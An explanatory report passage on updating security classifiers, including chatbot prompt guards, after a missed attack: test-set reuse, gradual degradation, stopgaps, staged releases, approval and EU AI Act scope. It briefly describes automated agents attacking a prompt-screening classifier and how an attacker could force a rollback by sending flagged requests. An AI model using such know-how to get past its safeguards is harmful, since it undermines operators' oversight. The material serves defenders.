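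The method reduced negative flips from 14.04% to 9.26% on one collection of images, and from 9.15% to about 6.0% on a larger one. One version also slightly reduced the overall error rate on both. This added benefit has no obvious use in a classifier that only separates hostile inputs from harmless ones, because a new attack adds no new category.

### Why a test set wears out

A test set becomes less useful each time its results influence the next update. If a team sees which three emails a candidate missed and adjusts the training until it catches them, those emails no longer show how well it handles emails it wasn't adjusted for. Repeated attempts can mislead even a team that never looks at individual inputs. If each of 20 useless updates has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%.

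In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied the reuse of test data for medical software, where good test data are scarce. Their first safeguard is to tell developers only whether an update passed. Developers can still adapt their next update to that result, but in fewer ways. There is one possible first update, then two possible second ones (one after a pass and one after a failure), then four possible third ones. Over 20 updates, there are 2²⁰ − 1 possible candidates, or just over a million.

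The simplest way to limit the total chance of a wrong approval to 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among all the candidates. With a million candidates, almost no update could pass. Feng and colleagues make the tests less strict by reusing each approved update's share of the 5%. With two planned updates there are three possible candidates, so the first must pass at the 1.67% level. If it does, its share moves to the next candidate, which then has to pass only at the 3.33% level. They can relax the standard further when successive versions are similar, because similar versions tend to get similar test results. In their experiments, these methods kept the chance of a wrong approval within the limit and approved substantially more good updates than earlier corrections did.

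A security team should keep adding newly discovered attacks to its test sets and reserve some test data for final decisions only. Statistical methods can correct for overuse of a test set, but they can't make old attacks representative of new ones.

### How small losses add up

Even with fresh test data, a classifier can gradually get worse if each update only has to perform nearly as well as the previous one. If the test allows each update to lose half a percentage point, 20 updates can lose ten points in total without any of them failing.

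Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from trials in which each new drug has to be nearly as good as the last. In their simulations, an update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the software identified) or specificity (the share of healthy patients that it correctly cleared) and worsened neither by more than five percentage points.

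In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each version. In another, the proposed versions improved at first, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the sensitivity of the final approved version.

| Rule for approving updates | Versions that gradually get worse | Versions that improve, then fluctuate |
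|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with only the last approved version allowed a steady decline. Comparing it with only the first version prevented that but allowed later versions to lose most of what earlier updates had gained. The last rule, which limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds, did well in both simulations. Each new candidate uses part of that allowance until its tests drop out of the window.

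The stricter rule delays the approval of good updates. In a simulation where every proposed version was four points better than the last approved one, average sensitivity over the simulation was 75.3% under the stricter rule, compared with 77.1% when the software had to beat only the last approved version.

The guarantee also assumes that the patients stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of versions change over time, average sensitivity under the strict rule was 68.7%, lower than the 71.2% from never updating. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for rules that work when the data change. Security classifiers face this harder problem because attackers change their methods in response to updates.

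Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval with a thorough human review every couple of years. A security team would probably need to do this review more often because attack methods change quickly. The team can also keep the weights of earlier versions and run them on current test data alongside each candidate. This would reveal a slow decline that would not show up in comparisons with only the last version.

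## How can defenders respond quickly without releasing an untested update?

Defenders can usually respond within hours by adding a temporary measure, such as a narrow rule or a lower threshold, and keeping the current weights until they have tested the retrained version. Releasing an untested update makes sense mainly when the attack does heavy damage every hour and no temporary measure works, or when a bad release is quick and easy to undo. Releasing the new version in stages reveals crashes and false alarms but little about missed attacks, because a small share of traffic contains hardly any of them.

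### What waiting costs

A serious objection to testing first is that the attack continues while the team runs its tests. Waiting is therefore certain to cause harm, whereas releasing an untested update only might. Other attackers may also learn the method in the meantime.

Suppose the attack costs 10 units an hour and testing takes 24 hours, so waiting costs 240 units. An untested update would stop the attack at once but has a 5% chance of a failure costing 10,000 units, an expected cost of 500. Waiting is better here. In general, it is better if:

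c · T < (p − q) · L

where c is the attack's cost per hour, T is the testing time in hours, p and q are the chances that an untested and a tested update will fail, and L is the cost of a failure. The table takes q as zero.

| Situation | Cost of waiting 24 hours | Expected cost of releasing now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack costs 10 units an hour | 240 | 500 | Wait |
| The attack costs 30 units an hour | 720 | 500 | Release now |
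| The attack costs 10 units an hour, and a quick rollback limits a failure to 1,000 units | 240 | 50 | Release now |
| The attack costs 30 units an hour, but a stopgap costing 2 units an hour prevents 90% of the harm | 120 | 500 | Wait |

Real tests miss some failures. If they catch four in five, a tested update still has a 1% chance of failing, which adds 100 units to the expected loss from waiting. The answer in the first row also reverses if an untested update has a 2% chance of failing instead of 5%, and few teams have released enough updates to tell those two rates apart.

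Relying on rollback if an update fails is often riskier than it looks. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, but the computers had already crashed. Restoring the old classifier also lets the missed attack through again. A stopgap is therefore usually a better way to allow time for testing, which may not take long. In its experiment with human attackers, Anthropic took one to two hours to evaluate a classifier.

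### Stopgaps that leave the weights alone

The table compares five stopgaps in the running example, which has a million requests a day. The middle three use the example's lower threshold, at which the classifier falsely flags about 10,000 requests a day instead of 1,000.

| Stopgap | Daily cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule with an expiry date | A few false alarms, if the pattern is rare | The attacker can change the pattern |
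| Lower threshold | About 9,000 more false alarms | It can't catch an attack that scores close to zero |
| Sending flagged requests to a less capable model | About 9,000 more harmless requests get a weaker answer | The weaker model may still help the attacker |
| Human review of flagged requests | About 1,700 hours of work, and a delay for each request | Reviewers make mistakes |
| Suspension | All 999,900 harmless requests go unanswered | The attack can resume when the service does |

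A narrow rule takes the least work, but old rules accumulate. If a team adds one rule a week and each falsely flags five requests a day, then after a year the rules will falsely flag 260 requests a day. If each rule expires after two weeks unless somebody renews it, that number stays near ten. The team should also test a new rule on a day's logged traffic before turning it on, because a Microsoft rule for web addresses quarantined legitimate mail for a week.

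Some rules are too narrow to be useful even for a day. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) describes rules that exempt a known harmless file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents. The hash of an Office document changes whenever somebody edits and saves it, so the false alarm returns. A rule that blocks a malicious document by its hash fails for the same reason.

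Before lowering the threshold, the team should check the missed attack's score. A small change will catch an attack that scored 0.45, but catching one that scored 0.01 would mean flagging a great deal of harmless traffic too. The team can also lower the threshold for only part of the traffic. If the attack works only in requests that contain code, and these account for 5% of the extra false alarms, lowering the threshold for those requests alone reduces the extra false alarms from 9,000 a day to 450.

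Anthropic rerouted requests flagged by its Fable 5 classifiers to a weaker model. Rerouting disrupts harmless users less than refusal does, but it only protects against attacks that need the stronger model. A mail provider could similarly deliver a suspicious message with its links disabled.

Human review is practical only for a small number of inputs. If a rule matches 100 requests a day, two people can check them all at ten minutes each, and their decisions supply labels for retraining. Reviewing everything above the lower threshold would take more than 200 people.

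Operators can also suspend only part of a service. If attackers are using a browser agent to send emails, the operator can turn off sending and let the agent keep reading pages. Full suspension, as with Fable 5, stops the attack on that service but prevents everyone else from using it.

### A small correction beside the main model

Another option is to leave the main model unchanged and add a small model beside it that engineers can correct quickly. Raff and colleagues, including Filar, who worked at the security software company Elastic, tested this on malicious macros (macros are small programs inside Office documents). A detector already in use kept flagging 58 harmless files, most of them from two widely used financial tools. The files' scores ranged from near 0% to near 100%, so no reasonable threshold would have cleared them all.

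In their method, a neural network converts each file into a list of numbers, x. A simple local model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the file if the sum is above zero. When a user reports a false alarm, the local model makes the smallest change to its weights, w, that fully corrects the mistake:

new w = w + τ · y · x, with τ = (1 − y · (w · x)) / ‖x‖²

Here y is 1 for a malicious file and −1 for a harmless one, and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared numbers in x. This method is called passive-aggressive learning because it leaves the model unchanged when the model is right and fully corrects the error when the model is wrong.

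Suppose the weights are (1, 0.5) and a harmless file has the numbers (1, 2). The weighted sum is 2, so the model flags the file. The formula gives τ = 0.6 and new weights of (0.4, −0.7), which lower the sum to −1 and clear the file. But the same update lowers the sum for a malicious file with the numbers (1, 1) from 1.5 to −0.3, so the model now misses it.

Raff and colleagues presented the 58 files in 200 random orders and corrected the local model after each false alarm. The model made 2.5 mistakes on average and never more than five. Ordinary gradient steps, which only partly correct each mistake, left at least 13 mistakes.

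At a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, the local model caught only 58.35% of the malware in a large test set, while the main model caught 99.65%. After the corrections, the local model caught only about 28% at its original threshold. Its false-alarm rate had also fallen far below the 0.1% target, so the vendor could reset the threshold, which brought detection back to about 58%. Because the local model misses so much malware, the researchers would use it only for customers who had these false alarms, and would switch them back once a new main model handled their files correctly. They also suggest running both models and treating disagreements as lower-priority alerts.

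To guard against bad corrections, the researchers summarise the training data as 1,024 clusters and estimate how each correction would affect the model's overall ability to separate malware from harmless files. They always compare the corrected model with the original, so that a series of small losses can't go unnoticed. When they deliberately corrected the model with wrong labels, the estimates closely matched the actual damage. An overall estimate could still miss a correction that lets through just one malware family, and the study excludes attackers who try to fool the detector.

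The experiment also dealt only with false alarms. Setting y to 1 in the formula would make the local model flag a missed attack, but Raff and colleagues didn't test that. A team that tried it could let the local model add flags but not cancel the main model's, so no existing detections would be lost. The local model could still raise false alarms on harmless files that resemble the attack. At a rate of 0.1%, that could mean up to 1,000 more false alarms a day in the running example.

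### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the new version more influence only after it passes the previous stage. The figures below use the running example, in which 100 of a million daily requests are hostile.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline gate | Forgotten attacks, false alarms on known look-alikes | Faults in the live system, traffic unlike the test sets |
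| Shadow run on all traffic | A rise in false alarms from about 42 to 125 an hour | Attacks that both versions let through, users' reactions to being blocked |
| Acting on 1% of traffic | Crashes, missing features, complaints | Most attacks, since only about one a day arrives |
| Acting on 10%, then more | Problems for smaller groups of users | Rare attack families |
| Monitoring after full release | Slow changes in flags and complaints | Missed attacks that nobody reports |

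In a shadow run, which Moore describes at Abnormal, the new version scores live mail without acting on it. The next stage, when the detector starts to act, is the main way the company learns how many of the flagged messages are attacks. A shadow run quickly reveals a large rise in false alarms but is slow to reveal forgetting. If 100 attacks arrive a day and an old attack family accounts for 1% of them, the run sees only one example a day on average, and somebody has to recognise it.

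Releasing an update to 1% of traffic limits the damage from a crash or a bad interaction with other software, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the update detects attacks. On about 37% of days, that 1% would contain no attacks, and collecting 100 attacks would take more than three months. One day of that traffic is also unlikely to include any of the rarer harmless inputs that resemble attacks.

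While the new version handles 1% of traffic, the old version still handles the other 99%, so the team needs to keep its stopgap in place until the release is complete. It should also assign each account to one version. If the system chose a version at random for each request, an attacker could repeat a blocked request until it reached the old version.

Since few real attacks arrive, the team can run held-out examples of old attacks through the live system, marked so that they do no harm if they get through. This checks whether the retrained classifier still catches old attacks. It also tests the full path from input to block, including whether the live system supplies the features the classifier needs. It can't reveal a weakness to attacks the team doesn't know about.

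A team can roll back fastest if it chooses the trigger in advance and keeps the old weights, threshold and supporting code ready to run. The retrained version in the running example flags about 0.3% of requests, so the team might restore the old version automatically if that share passes 0.5% in any hour. But an attacker could then force a rollback by sending about 80 extra requests that the classifier flags. Counting flagged accounts instead of flagged requests makes this harder, and having a person confirm the rollback may be worth a few minutes' delay.

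### How practitioners gate automatic retraining

Companies that retrain automatically describe similar release checks, but they publish little evidence of how well the checks work. In Moore's sample configuration, a new spam model has to beat the old one both offline and on live mail. This is the vendor's own account, and Moore doesn't say how often a model failed or whether a bad one ever passed.

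The sample uses the most recent week of mail both to calibrate the scores and to test the model, which could make any result that depends on a threshold look too good. It also lacks a separate test for each old attack family. Abnormal's system does record how the team trained and tested each model. Before Abnormal built it, engineers sometimes couldn't find out what data an old model had been trained on, which would make it hard to remove a bad batch and retrain.

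SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes a release check for a classifier that screens prompts. Automated agents keep attacking the live model, and confirmed misses and wrongly blocked prompts go into the next round of training. A new version ships only if its recall (the share of attacks it catches) does not fall and its false positives stay within an allowed level. The abstract is a practitioner's description of his own system and gives no results or limits.

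A fixed limit on false alarms prevents a gradual rise, because every version has to meet the same limit. The requirement that performance "holds" could be weaker. If it means that each version must be nearly as good as the last, it allows the slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. The agents also ease the time pressure, because when they find a miss before any attacker does, waiting a day for tests adds little risk.

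### Who may approve a change

Approval should depend on how much harm a change could do and how easily the team can reverse it. An on-call engineer could reasonably add an expiring rule or restore the previous version without anyone else's approval, even at night. New weights need approval from somebody who didn't train them, and a full suspension needs approval from a manager authorized to accept the loss of service. Raff and colleagues' system similarly makes a customer's correction automatically if the estimated damage is small, and otherwise sends the file to an expert.

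A team can also get approval for a kind of change in advance. US medical-device rules allow this through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described without a new application for each one.

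The guidance covers only medical devices, but a security team could write a similar plan for a mail filter, malware detector or chatbot guard. The plan might allow retraining on a new attack if no single source supplies more than 5% of the training data, the false alarm rate stays below 0.3%, and the detection rate for each old attack family falls by no more than a set amount. The team can agree on these tests without knowing what the next attack will be, before anyone is under pressure to skip them.

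### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules for systems that keep learning apply only to high-risk systems, which include credit-scoring systems and safety components in power and water networks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to make a system robust. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

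According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements, needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it in advance and included it in the documents for the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes such learning as automatic adaptation. A one-off retraining by engineers after a surprise attack doesn't fit that description well, so the provider may have to decide whether the update could affect compliance.

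The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these rules. Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The postponement doesn't list the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so Article 43 appears to apply from the general date of August 2, 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because the requirements that an assessment would check start later.

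Most high-risk systems on the market before the new dates will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The recital explaining this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it's unclear whether an update after a missed attack could end it.

Most of the classifiers discussed here fall outside the high-risk category. The credit-scoring entry in the Act's list, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, according to *Recital 55*, on ai-act-law.eu. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists a system that monitors an energy grid's networks for intruders as out of scope, but one that looks for anomalies in the grid's operation to support shutdown decisions as in scope. These examples are based on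 draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include ordinary mail filters, malware detectors or chatbot guards. A guard inside a high-risk product, such as a tool that screens job applicants, could still be assessed as part of that product. Article 55 sets separate cybersecurity duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, but using such a model in a chatbot doesn't by itself make Articles 15 and 43 apply to the chatbot's guard.
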